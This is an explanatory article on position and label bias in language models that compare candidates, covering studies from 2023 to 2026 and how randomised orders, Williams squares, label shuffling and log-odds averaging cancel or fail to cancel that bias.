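# Randomised Order and Blank Placeholders in Language-Model Comparisons

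## What goes wrong when a language model compares candidates in a list?

People often use large language models to choose the best of several candidates, such as chatbot answers, job applicants, tools for a software agent or options in an exam question. Usually one prompt contains all the candidates, and the model's choice depends partly on the prompt's layout. Moving a winning candidate from the top of the list to the bottom, or changing its label from "A" to "B", can make it lose even though its content is the same. Papers on the subject mostly call this effect position bias or order sensitivity.

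Researchers control for position bias in two main ways. Counterbalancing puts each candidate in every position equally often and combines the results. The other method replaces all the candidates with blanks and records which position the model picks.

### Three applicants, six orders

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and hire a nurse. Two kinds of experience counted equally. They listed three applicants in the prompt and asked for a single-letter reply.

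| Label | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

Applicant C is there to lose, since A has a year more of both. A and B are as good as level, with nine years each, so a recruiter could reasonably hire either. What a recruiter should not do is change the verdict because somebody stapled the files together in a different order. Three applicants can stand in six orders. Valkanova and Yordanov ran all six, and the chance of the same applicant getting the job depended strongly on the order. (Their real subject was whether a hopeless C makes A look better. They had to average over the six orders before they could measure it.)

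*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) gives an example of a model changing its answer when the options are reordered. GPT-4 first answered a common-sense question with "hen house". After the options under A, C and E swapped places, it answered "outside of bedroom window".

The nurses are the candidates, called options in papers on multiple-choice questions. The fixed wording around them is the template, which here has three gaps. A gap's position in the list is its slot, and the letter beside the slot is its label. The model returns only the label. If the winning candidate changes when the same candidates appear in a new order, the choice has flipped, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which that happens. A flip rate means little unless one knows which reorderings were tried. Swapping two candidates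 gives a model one chance to flip, while running all six orders of three nurses gives it five.

In listwise judging, a recruiter shows the model all the applicants in one list. The recruiter could also have it compare two at a time, which is pairwise judging, or give one applicant alone a score or a yes or no, which is pointwise judging. A prompt with only one candidate has no order to affect the result, but it also gives the model nothing to compare. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that grading answers singly may miss subtle differences between two of them. They also pointed out that the number of pairs grows quadratically, so three nurses make 3 pairs and twenty make 190.

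People keep using lists because scoring each option alone, or pointwise, can be less accurate. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two open models and five sets of choice questions. Pointwise scoring got 63.3% right, against about 68% for one pass over the whole list.

### How a letter gets its probability

A language model reads the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The nurse prompt ends with "Your choice is:", so the relevant tokens are A, B and C. The experimenter keeps only their probabilities, adds together those for variants of the same letter (an "A" with a space before it is a separate token), and divides by the total so that the three shares sum to one. If A gets 0.48, B 0.24 and C 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other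 tokens, the shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Valkanova and Yordanov did this with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they drew 100 answers for each order and counted how often each letter came up.

That calculation doesn't refer to any nurse. It assigns 0.60 to the letter A, so whichever nurse is listed as A gets 0.60.

A single-pass decision model is a product built on this kind of readout. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it in *What Can't Jev Decide?* as a model that takes a state (the facts of the case), a question and a list of options from the caller, and returns a probability for each option from one run through the network, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the model that started the trend, in September 2026, and open imitations followed within weeks. Some of their makers trained a model for the job, while others read the probabilities that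 an ordinary language model gives to the option letters. Papers also call single-pass decision models "System One" or "Jev-style" models.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows a typical request to a small System 1 model, Tev1-0.8B. The request contains an emergency-room note on a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pressure and very low blood pressure, along with three levels of urgency. The model returns 0.896 for immediate care, 0.061 for urgent and 0.043 for non-urgent.

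Confident numbers like these can come from the layout of the options as well as from a considered view of the patient. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. With "poor people" as option A, an open decision model called Laya answered A with probability 0.83. When the two options were swapped, so that A meant "rich people", Laya still answered A, with probability 0.84, and so reversed its answer.

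### Content, slot and label

When a model picks A from the nurse prompt, the reason could be the applicant's record, slot bias (a pull towards the first place in the list) or label bias (a pull towards the letter A wherever it appears). In one fixed order, all three favour the same nurse, so rerunning the prompt cannot distinguish them. Reordering the nurses while keeping the letters in place separates the effect of the record from the two biases. It does not separate slot bias from label bias, because the first nurse on the list is always labelled A.

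An option's position and letter can together have a large effect on a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023; a different Zheng from the one behind MT-Bench) moved every correct answer in MMLU, a standard set of four-option exam questions, to the same letter. Llama-30B, an open model of the time, scored 68.2% with all the correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D.

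Researchers tested whether language models favour certain options in a list because of their letters or their positions. In one run they printed the letters out of order, and in another they removed the letters and had the model choose by content. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of the hit rate across options was 5.5 percentage points originally, 5.1 with the letters shuffled, and 1.0 with them removed. The researchers concluded that bias towards particular letters was a primary cause. Position bias was also present but irregular, strong in some models and marginal in others.

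Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied order and label independently in one experiment. They gave GPT-4 a reference set of items, such as five countries, and asked which of two other sets was closer to it, or farther from it. Each of the two sets appeared in both positions and under both labels, so an unbiased judge would pick the first-listed set half of the time. GPT-4 picked it 63% of the time, and picked B over C 74% of the time. Most people would probably label the sets A, B, C in order and ask for the closer one by default. With that layout, both biases favoured the same set, and GPT-4 chose it in 92% of cases.

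The word "placeholder" has two uses in this work. A blank placeholder is an empty or meaningless text that stands where a candidate's content would go. If "N/A" replaces each nurse's record, for example, only the slot and label can affect the choice. A stand-in name replaces a candidate's identity but leaves the content alone, as when a judge compares "Assistant A" with "Assistant B" without being told which company's chatbot wrote which answer.

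Stand-in names for the candidates can bias a comparison. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in their prompt for the MT-Bench study, Claude-v1's bias towards the first answer fell from 75% of cases to 11%. They took this as a sign that the name "Assistant A" had caused some of the bias.

### The discoveries of 2023

By 2023 researchers had begun using GPT-4 to grade other chatbots, since human graders are slow and expensive. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a widely used grading template that shows a question and two answers and asks for a score out of ten for each. They ran it twice on 80 questions, reversing the order of the answers the second time. The answers came from Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, and ChatGPT.

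With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of 80 questions when its answer was listed first and on 82.5% (66 questions) when it was listed second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of the questions when listed first and 23.8% when listed second. The order affected the results even though the prompt template told the judge not to let it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the order of the answers mattered more when the contest was close. GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted on 46.3% of the questions when Vicuna faced ChatGPT. Against Alpaca-13B, a much weaker opponent, Vicuna won 92.5% of the questions whether its answer came first or second, and only 5% of the verdicts conflicted. GPT-4's verdicts were unstable on questions where the two scores differed by a point or less, and fairly stable where they differed by three points or more.

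Zheng and colleagues tested how consistently language models judge pairs of very similar answers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-3.5 answered every opening question twice, and three models then compared each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The researchers acknowledged that people could not always tell these answers apart either.

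In the same year, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied questions with a right answer, where changing the answer can lower the score. They worked out the best and worst scores a model could get if someone who knew the answers arranged the options. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57% with the options as given, but rearranging them could lower that to 27% or raise it to 80%. InstructGPT, an older model, ranged from about 25% to 99% on a set of logic puzzles. These extremes come from choosing the order separately for each question, and an ordinary shuffle would not produce them. Still, GPT-4's range was 13 points wide even on the logic puzzles, where it scored 92%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure among its top two or three options, and that position then decides which one it picks.

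### Close calls in 2026

Models have improved enormously since then, but order still affects their judgments. Lech Mazur (2026) released the LLM Position Bias Benchmark in April 2026, largely out of irritation that GPT-5.4 kept doing this in Mazur's own everyday comparison prompts. Each model compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the opposite order, and may decline to name a winner. Among the pairs that got a decision, the median model chose a different version when the order changed in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4, the worst model, did so in 66%. For a pair called "midnight bakery", GPT-5.4 answered "1" both times, choosing whichever version came first.

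The models reversed their choice on 45% of pairs when the order was swapped, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Guessing can't fully explain the reversals, however, because the models picked the story shown first 63% of the time on average. They also rated it higher, by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. Results varied widely between models. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro reversed its choice on only 20% of pairs, but its coverage was 55%, which suggests that it often named no winner. Mistral Large 3 went against the trend and gave higher ratings to the story shown second.

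The 45% figure comes from comparing two versions of a story that differ by a light edit. That is about as hard a case as anyone could set, so the figure should not be applied to a choice between a strong applicant and a weak one. More ordinary questions give lower figures. Huang and colleagues shuffled the options once on five sets of multiple-choice questions with 3 to 20 options each. Jev changed 5.3% of its answers on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed 13.2%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that option order changes most large models' accuracy on English exam questions by only a few points. However, accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change.

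Order can matter more when the list is longer. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sort bank customers' queries by intent, shuffling the options changed 4.7% of its answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were twenty. Software agents routinely choose from long lists, and the order is seldom chosen deliberately because it comes from a tool registry or the layout of a web page. Huang and colleagues point out that whoever controls the order can steer the answer.

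## How is a randomised comparison template built?

If the order of the candidates can steer the answer, a careful comparison must not let anyone choose that order, including the person running it. Researchers borrowed randomisation, a simple method, from experiments on people. Most mistakes in applying it come from leaving some feature of the prompt consistently paired with one candidate.

### From template to verdict

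Suppose a recruiter has four applicants, A, B, C and D. Those letters belong in the recruiter's own spreadsheet, and the model never sees them. The recruiter then does the following:

1. Write one template with four empty slots, and freeze everything else in it.
2. Choose a set of orders, and fill the slots with the applicants' records accordingly.
3. Assign labels to the slots in a separate draw.
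4. Send each finished prompt as a fresh request.
5. Look up which applicant had the label that the model returned.
6. Add up the results by applicant.

Freezing the template means keeping every character the same. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) kept theirs identical to the byte across thousands of requests, apart from one list of ten items. They checked that putting the list back in its original order reproduced the original file exactly. They also published the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even a single character.

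A program usually fills in the template. *ESBBQ and CABBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) adapted the stereotype benchmark BBQ to Spanish and Catalan, using templates with gaps marked NAME1 and NAME2. A program generates every combination of story, question and names, with the two names in both orders. For one pair of names, three versions of the story, two questions and two orders make 12 prompts. The 323 templates produced 27,320 prompts in each language.

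Labels need to be randomised separately from order, because otherwise a label can stay tied to one slot or one applicant. If the letter K always marks the first slot, the comparison is still fair, because every applicant gets a turn in that slot with that letter, but slot bias can't be separated from label bias. If K always marks applicant A, A keeps any advantage the letter brings, however often the recruiter reorders the files.

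Here is an invented run with four orders and freshly drawn labels:

| Order in the prompt | Labels, top to bottom | Model's reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | R, K, T, P | R | A |
| B, C, A, D | T, R, P, K | P | A |
| C, D, B, A | K, P, R, T | K | C |
| D, A, C, B | P, T, K, R | T | A |

A won three times out of four when the votes are counted by applicant, but counting only the letters in the replies gives a four-way tie, with one vote each.

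Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a repeated letter for a firm opinion. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist of requirements, showing each pair in both orders. The model named a winner every time. In 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same slot in both orders, and so picked a different answer each time. Counting the raw letters would have made those 58 pairs look like the judge's most consistent decisions. Usami and colleagues converted each letter to the answer it stood for before every analysis of order.

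### One request at a time

In a comparison of applicants, each prompt should start a new conversation, because a model that can see its previous answer may stick to it or try to be consistent with it. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) instead puts the model's first answer into the conversation before asking the second question, to measure how one question affects the next.

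Even when each prompt is sent as a fresh request, a provider can change something on its servers halfway through a run. If all the prompts with A on top went out in the morning and all those with D on top in the afternoon, the change will look like an effect of order. Usami and colleagues used a fixed schedule of calls in their initial study and acknowledged this weakness, then repeated the study with the sequence of calls balanced as well. They add that the interpretation still depends on the service staying stable, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model give its most probable answer.

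Some replies will also be missing or unusable. Vega-Barbas and colleagues planned 7,200 replies. Forty, 38 of them from the same model, never arrived despite up to four retries, and another 78 were unusable, such as a single character repeated many times. Losing under 2% of the replies does little harm if the losses are unrelated to the order. But a model might refuse to answer mainly when applicant D comes first, and discarding those refusals would remove some of D's turns in first place, so it is worth recording the order and labels of failed requests as well as successful ones.

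### The same treatment for every candidate

Every candidate has to be tested in the same set of orders and wordings. The simplest mistake is to keep a candidate in the same slot throughout. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, with ChatGPT as the judge, an evaluator who always listed Vicuna second would have reported a decisive win for Vicuna.

A wording tied to one candidate is harder to spot. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, pairs of short documents that contradicted each other. One might recommend "Agile" and the other "Waterfall", two ways of running a software project. The study used only 13 such word pairs but tried ten styles of presentation, and Gemma leaned towards the document it read first in all ten. The lean ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities). If two answers were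 otherwise equally likely, Gemma would pick the first 54% of the time in the style with the smallest lean and 71% of the time in the style with the largest.

If the recruiter tests applicant A at the top of a prompt in the second style and applicant B at the top of a prompt in the first, each applicant is at the top once, but A benefits much more from it. To avoid this, the recruiter has to use each style with every order.

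Fitch also describes a fault that swapping the order doesn't fix. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model favours a newer document over an older one, and the newer one always recommends Waterfall. Printing the documents in both orders controls for position, but "Waterfall" is still always the newer document's recommendation, so a model that favours the word will seem to favour newer information.

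An invented example shows how far off the result can be. Suppose the word "Waterfall" adds 1.0 to the model's log-odds, being the newer document adds 0.5, and coming first adds 0.4.

| First document | Second document | Log-odds for Waterfall |
|---|---|---|
| Older: Agile | Newer: Waterfall | 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 |
| Newer: Waterfall | Older: Agile | 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Older: Waterfall | Newer: Agile | 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
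| Newer: Agile | Older: Waterfall | 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |

A researcher who runs only the first two prompts gets an average of 1.5 and estimates the effect of newness at three times its true size. With all four prompts, the averages are 1.5 when Waterfall is the newer advice and 0.5 when it is the older. Half the difference between them is 0.5, which is the true effect of newness. Fitch ran every word pair through these four arrangements.

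### Which orders to run

Four applicants can stand in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and the recruiter could simply run them all. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 orders, so for longer lists people need a smaller set. The usual designs compare like this for four candidates:

| Design | Requests | Times each candidate comes first | B directly after A | A directly after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
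| Rotations | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Williams square | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draws | 12 | 3 on average | 3 on average | 3 on average |

The rotations are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. From one order to the next, the first applicant moves to the end and the others move up one place. Written under one another, the four orders form a Latin square, a grid in which every applicant appears once in each row and once in each column, so these four orders are enough to put every applicant in every slot once.

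Rotation doesn't balance which file follows which, though. B comes straight after A in three of the four rotations, and A never comes straight after B. If the model judges each file partly against the one it has just read, and A is outstanding, B will look worse than it should in those three rotations.

A Williams square fixes this for the same four requests by using the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Every applicant still appears once in each slot, and also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. The orders form mirror pairs (CDBA is ABDC backwards), so any applicant appears above any other in exactly two of the four, whereas A appears above B in three of the rotations.

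When the number of candidates is odd, the Williams method uses twice as many orders as candidates. With three candidates, this means all six possible orders, because the only Latin squares are sets of rotations and no three orders can balance which candidate follows which. *Ptolemy* (2026) gives an example from research with human participants, where the method is commonly used. Twelve people tried out three data-analysis interfaces, and two people used each of the six orders.

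Random draws are the easiest method. The program shuffles the files before each request, which works for any number of candidates, but some may come first more often than others by chance. With four applicants and 12 draws, each applicant comes first 3 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(12 × ¼ × ¾) = 1.5, so coming first once or five times is not unusual. There is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one applicant never comes first. If the model always picked the first file, the draws alone would determine how often it picked each applicant.

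Three passes through the Williams square also take 12 requests, and they put each applicant in each slot exactly three times. With many more requests, the difference between the square and random ordering matters little. Over 1,200 random draws, an applicant comes first 300 times on average with a standard deviation of 15, so a typical deviation is 5% of the expected count, compared with 50% over 12 draws.

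The recruiter can balance the labels in the same way. If she runs each of the four Williams orders with four rotations of the labels, every applicant appears in every slot under every label exactly once. This takes 16 requests, while crossing all 24 orders with all 24 label assignments would take 576.

### Ten cultures, ten therapies and fifty jokes

Rahman and Salam (2026) used Latin squares in *CCD-Bench*. They collected 2,182 everyday dilemmas and gave each one ten possible answers, written to reflect the values of ten cultural regions. Seventeen models picked an answer and justified it. The dilemmas fell into seven domains, such as family and work, and each domain had its own ten-by-ten square. The balance couldn't be perfect, since 2,182 is not a multiple of ten, but by their measure it reached about 99.8%.

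That balance holds across the whole collection. The 36,977 valid choices come to about one per model per dilemma, so a model saw a given dilemma in a single order. This is enough to compare regions overall, but not to determine which answer a model would prefer on a particular dilemma, because the model saw each answer in only one slot.

Slot position still affected the results. If it had no effect, each region's answers would get about 10% of their wins from each slot. Nine of the ten regions got more than that from the first slot, including Confucian Asia (15.6%) and Eastern Europe (15.5%). The exception was Nordic Europe, which did slightly better from the fourth slot. Eastern Europe got only 6.4% of its wins from the eighth slot.

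Rahman and Salam call these effects negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, came out between 0.051 and 0.088, below the conventional threshold of 0.10. This seems fair for their main finding. Eastern European answers won 2,086 times, and the percentages imply about 323 wins from the first slot and 134 from the eighth. Each region's answers appeared in each slot roughly 3,700 times, so even in the first slot the Eastern European ones won only about 9% of the time. Nordic answers won 20.2% of all choices, and a slot effect of this size can't explain that gap. But the effect is not negligible for a person asking a model about one dilemma, because an Eastern European answer was more than twice as likely to win from the first slot as from the eighth.

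Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a Williams square with ten orders. Their sixteen models each read fifteen short psychotherapy cases and wrote an interpretation of each, choosing from a list of ten schools of therapy. Each order ran three times per case, for 30 runs per case and 450 per model. The researchers wanted to know how much the models' interpretations differed from one another, so they gave every model the same ten orders for every case. That way, no model could stand out just because it had seen different list orders.

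Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared candidates in pairs. In one task, seven open models chose the funnier joke from each of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 jokes. Each pair appeared in two orders and four wordings, two of which cast the model as a professional comedian. The labels were two letters drawn at random from the whole alphabet, so a joke could be K in one pair and T in another. A program matched the letter in each reply to its joke and discarded replies that contained neither letter.

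The published algorithm draws the labels once per pair, before the program goes through the wordings and orders. If the code follows it, a joke labelled K stays K in all eight prompts against that rival, and any preference the model has for the letter K favours that joke every time. This evens out over the joke's 49 rivals, so it is fine for a ranking of all 50. But Chawla and colleagues were testing whether a model's preferences go round in circles, with one joke beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. A preference for a letter in one pair could help to close such a circle. They repeated their test within each fixed wording and order, and the circles remained, but they did not run the matching test for labels. Anyone comparing only two candidates should swap the labels as well as the positions.

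### What Columbia's 50% measures

Columbia Business School's press release *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) presents the case for randomised prompts to a business audience. It reports that AI tools chose the first option 63% of the time over 5,447 prompts, and 64.29% of the time over 64,800 trials of a simpler task. It then gives figures of 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama after the researchers pooled the answers to many randomised prompts. These last two figures measure the share of something else, and the first option's share did not fall from about 64% to 50%.

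The press release is based on a paper by Brucks and Toubia, in which GPT-4 compared sets of countries and other items. The experiment had 180 comparisons, 30 in each of six categories. Each comparison had 32 prompts, which covered every combination of five two-way choices: the order of the sets, the order of the labels, letters or symbols as labels, "closer" or "farther" in the question, and whether to ask for an explanation. GPT-4 failed to answer 313 of the 5,760 prompts. It chose the first-listed set in 63.21% of the remaining 5,447, which is the total given in the press release.

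The larger experiment replaced the sets with single words. Of the 64,800 planned prompts, 64,311 produced usable answers, and 64.29% of those answers chose the first option. The experiment also tested a simpler remedy by ending a third of the prompts with the sentence "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items." GPT-4 still picked the first option 63.82% of the time, compared with 65.00% when the prompt included a claim that somebody had chosen the order. With Llama 3.1, adding either sentence made the model favour the second option instead.

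The 50% figure comes from the experiment with sets. For each comparison, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over the 32 prompts, then measured how often the winner was "Set 2". This was the researchers' label for one of the sets, which appeared first in half of the prompts. They had filled both sets at random from the same list, so neither should win more often over many comparisons. Set 2 won 50.01% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.06% with Llama 3.1. On the same measure, Set 2 won every time with the worst single prompts.

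(The decimals are a little odd. Out of 180 majority verdicts, 90 wins make 50.00% and 91 make 50.56%, with nothing in between unless ties count as halves, and even then 50.01% is out of reach. It would fit 2,724 of the 5,447 individual answers, or an estimate from a statistical model. Either way it describes how often Set 2 won.)

The figure shows that pooling stopped the layout from favouring one arbitrary set over the other. GPT-4 still favoured whichever set came first, since the same prompts produced the 63%, but pooling gave both sets that advantage equally. The figure does not show that the pooled verdicts were accurate. A model that ignored the countries and always picked the first set would split its 32 answers 16 to 16 on every comparison, and Set 2 would again get exactly 50%. Brucks and Toubia acknowledge that a coin flip would be just as unbiased, and they ran a separate check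 on single words, in which pooling did improve accuracy.

A real model can give the same answer letter whatever the order of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a dilemma about values twenty times with the options in one order and twenty times with them swapped. It answered B all forty times, so the pooled result was 50% for each side, the same as for a model with no preference between them. Won and colleagues therefore want researchers to report, next to any pooled figure, how often a model's usual letter stays the same after the swap. For Opus, used through Anthropic's command-line program, it stayed the same on 11 of 18 dilemmas, compared with about six expected by chance for an indifferent model.

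## Which biases does averaging over slots cancel exactly?

Counterbalancing puts every candidate in every slot equally often, but this doesn't guarantee that slot bias cancels. The result also depends on how the recruiter combines the answers. She can average the probabilities, average their logarithms or count the choices, and each method can give a different result from the same prompts. Averaging the logarithms removes slot bias exactly if the bias has a particular form.

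### The additive model

Suppose each candidate has a fixed content score, c, and each slot has a fixed bonus, b, so that candidate i in slot j scores c_i + b_j. A language model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The difference between two candidates' scores therefore equals the log-odds of one against the other. If the first slot is always labelled A, the second B and so on, each slot's bonus includes any bias toward its letter.

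Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove that rotation can remove such bonuses completely. AnyJev is open-source software from Nokia that makes an ordinary open language model work as a single-pass decision model. It runs every rotation of the list and averages the logarithms of each candidate's probabilities. For K candidates the proof goes like this:

1. In one prompt, the log-probability of candidate i is c_i + b_j − log Z, where j is the candidate's slot and Z is the total that the model divides by.
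2. Z varies from prompt to prompt, but within a prompt it is the same for every candidate.
3. Over the K rotations, candidate i occupies each slot once. Its log-probabilities add up to K × c_i, plus b_1 + b_2 + … + b_K, minus the sum of the K values of log Z.
4. Only K × c_i depends on the candidate. Dividing the sum by K gives c_i plus a constant that everyone shares.
5. Raising e to these averages and dividing by their total removes the constant. The results are the probabilities the model would have given with no slot bonuses at all.

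The proof uses the rotations only in its third line, which requires each candidate to appear in each slot equally often. A Williams square or the full set of orders also meets this requirement.

Running the list once forwards and once backwards takes less compute, but each candidate gets only the bonuses of its original slot and the slot at the same distance from the other end of the list. The bonuses cancel only if every such pair has the same total, which is always true with two candidates but not always with more. If a model favours both ends of a three-item list, with bonuses of 2, 0 and 2, the middle candidate gets nothing in either order while the other two get 2 each time. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this shortcut on 41 open models by multiplying each option's probabilities from the two orders, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. This reduced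 the number of questions whose answers changed under rotation by about a third.

### Log-odds, probabilities and votes

Suppose candidate X's content is better than candidate Y's by 0.5 in log-odds, and coming first adds 1.5. A bonus of that size is realistic, since Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, which favoured the second answer.

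When X comes first, its log-odds are 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. When it comes second, Y gets the bonus and X's log-odds are 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0.

| What the recruiter records | X first | X second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for X | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5, or a probability of 0.622 |
| Probability of X | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |
| Choice | X | Y | Tie |

Averaging the log-odds over slots gives the true content gap, but averaging the probabilities gives a result too close to one half. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that this happens whenever there is both a slot bonus and a content gap, and that the lead over one half is multiplied by (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), where t is the hyperbolic tangent of half the slot bonus and u is the hyperbolic tangent of half the content gap. For X, this factor is 0.61, which reduces the lead from 0.122 to 0.075.

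The figure of 0.575 is how often X would win if a coin toss decided the order each time, whereas 0.622 is how often it would win if order had no effect. With two candidates, both figures always favour the same one, as Cai and colleagues also prove. Xu and colleagues found that ignoring Claude Sonnet 4.6's large bonus did not harm its rankings when every pair appeared in both orders. The simpler method still picked all five of the best answers from each pool of 30.

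With three candidates, averaging probabilities over the rotations can pick the wrong winner. In an invented example, A, B and C have content scores of 1.0, 1.2 and −1.0, and the three slots have bonuses of 2, 0 and −2.

| Order in the prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.856 | 0.142 | 0.002 |
| B, C, A | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.015 |
| C, A, B | 0.462 | 0.076 | 0.462 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.444 | 0.396 | 0.160 |
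| Average of the logarithms, rescaled | 0.424 | 0.518 | 0.057 |

B has the best content, but A has the highest average probability over the three orders. This is because A is in the middle slot when the weak C is on top, while B is in the middle slot when A is on top. Averaging the probabilities over all six orders puts B first, by 0.438 to 0.408. Averaging the log probabilities puts B first with only three orders.

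Comparing groups of candidates by their average acceptance rates brings a different problem, which more data can make worse. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) simulated a judge that accepts or rejects items. They gave it two groups of 15 with the same average quality in log-odds, but quality varied much more in one group. The average acceptance rate favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations over 30 rounds of judging, and in 98% over 150 rounds.

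Two groups with the same average log-odds can have different average acceptance rates, because log-odds and probability are not linearly related. If two items both score −0.5, each has a 38% chance of acceptance. Items at 1.0 and −2.0 have the same average score, but their chances are 73% and 12%, which average 43%. Acceptance rates are therefore the right measure of how many items the judge would accept, but not of which group is better on average, as Li and Ding define it.

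The reasoning so far assumes that each slot adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) averages probabilities over the rotations and proves that this cancels the bias exactly if each slot adds a fixed amount to the probability itself. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell which assumption is right, since 0.881 and 0.269 are also 0.575 plus and minus 0.306. But a fixed addition to the probability can't hold everywhere, because adding 0.306 to a probability of 0.9 would take it above 1.

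The log-odds version also predicts that order matters less when one candidate is far better. If X's content lead were 3 instead of 0.5, moving it from first to second would only lower its probability from 0.989 to 0.818. That fits Wang and colleagues' 2023 finding that GPT-4's verdicts were unstable on close pairs and fairly steady on lopsided ones.

A drawback of logarithms is that a single tiny probability can outweigh all the others. Suppose X gets 0.9 in three prompts against Y and 0.0001 in a fourth. The probabilities average 0.675, but the average of the log-odds converts back to a probability of only 0.34. If the fourth prompt was faulty, averaging the log-odds has made Y the winner because of that one prompt.

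Counting choices loses the most information. The first slot wins both times, so X and Y tie and the content gap of 0.5 is lost. A gap of 0.1 or 1.4 would also have produced a tie, while a gap of 1.6 would have given X both votes. Ok and colleagues point out that ties also occur on longer lists, where a model that answers A under every rotation gives every option one vote.

When a provider hides the probabilities, the recruiter can estimate them by asking for many answers to the same prompt, as Valkanova and Yordanov did with GPT-4. The temperature must be above zero so that the answers can vary. The counts also need a small correction, such as adding half a vote to each candidate, because a candidate chosen 100 times out of 100 would otherwise have infinite log-odds.

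### What does not cancel

The additive model assumes that the first slot gives every item the same bonus in log-odds. Suppose instead that the bonus is 1.5 for X and only 0.9 for Y, perhaps because X's record opens with its best line. X's log-odds are then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 when it comes first and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.8, which is above the unbiased value of 0.5 by 0.3, half the difference between the two bonuses.

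In general, an interaction adds a term d_ij that depends on both the candidate and the slot. Averaging over the slots leaves each candidate with its own average of d. No reordering can separate that average from the effect of the candidate's content, because the model never sees a candidate outside a slot. One could even argue that a candidate that does especially well in the first slot deserves credit for it.

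Neighbouring candidates cause a more awkward problem. Suppose applicant A is so good that whoever comes directly after A scores 0.8 lower. In the four rotations of ABCD, B follows A three times and no one else does, so B's average score falls by 0.6 and the others' scores don't change. If the recruiter had started from DCBA, D would have followed A three times and lost the 0.6 instead.

A Williams square spreads the penalty for following A evenly over B, C and D. Each follows A once in four prompts, so each loses 0.2 and the comparison among those three is fair again. A can't follow itself, so it still comes out 0.2 too far ahead of them, and more requests can't fix that.

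Li and Ding observed a neighbour effect in a slightly different setting, where models rated a batch of items one after another. Three models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency, and Claude's ratings depended on its previous three decisions.

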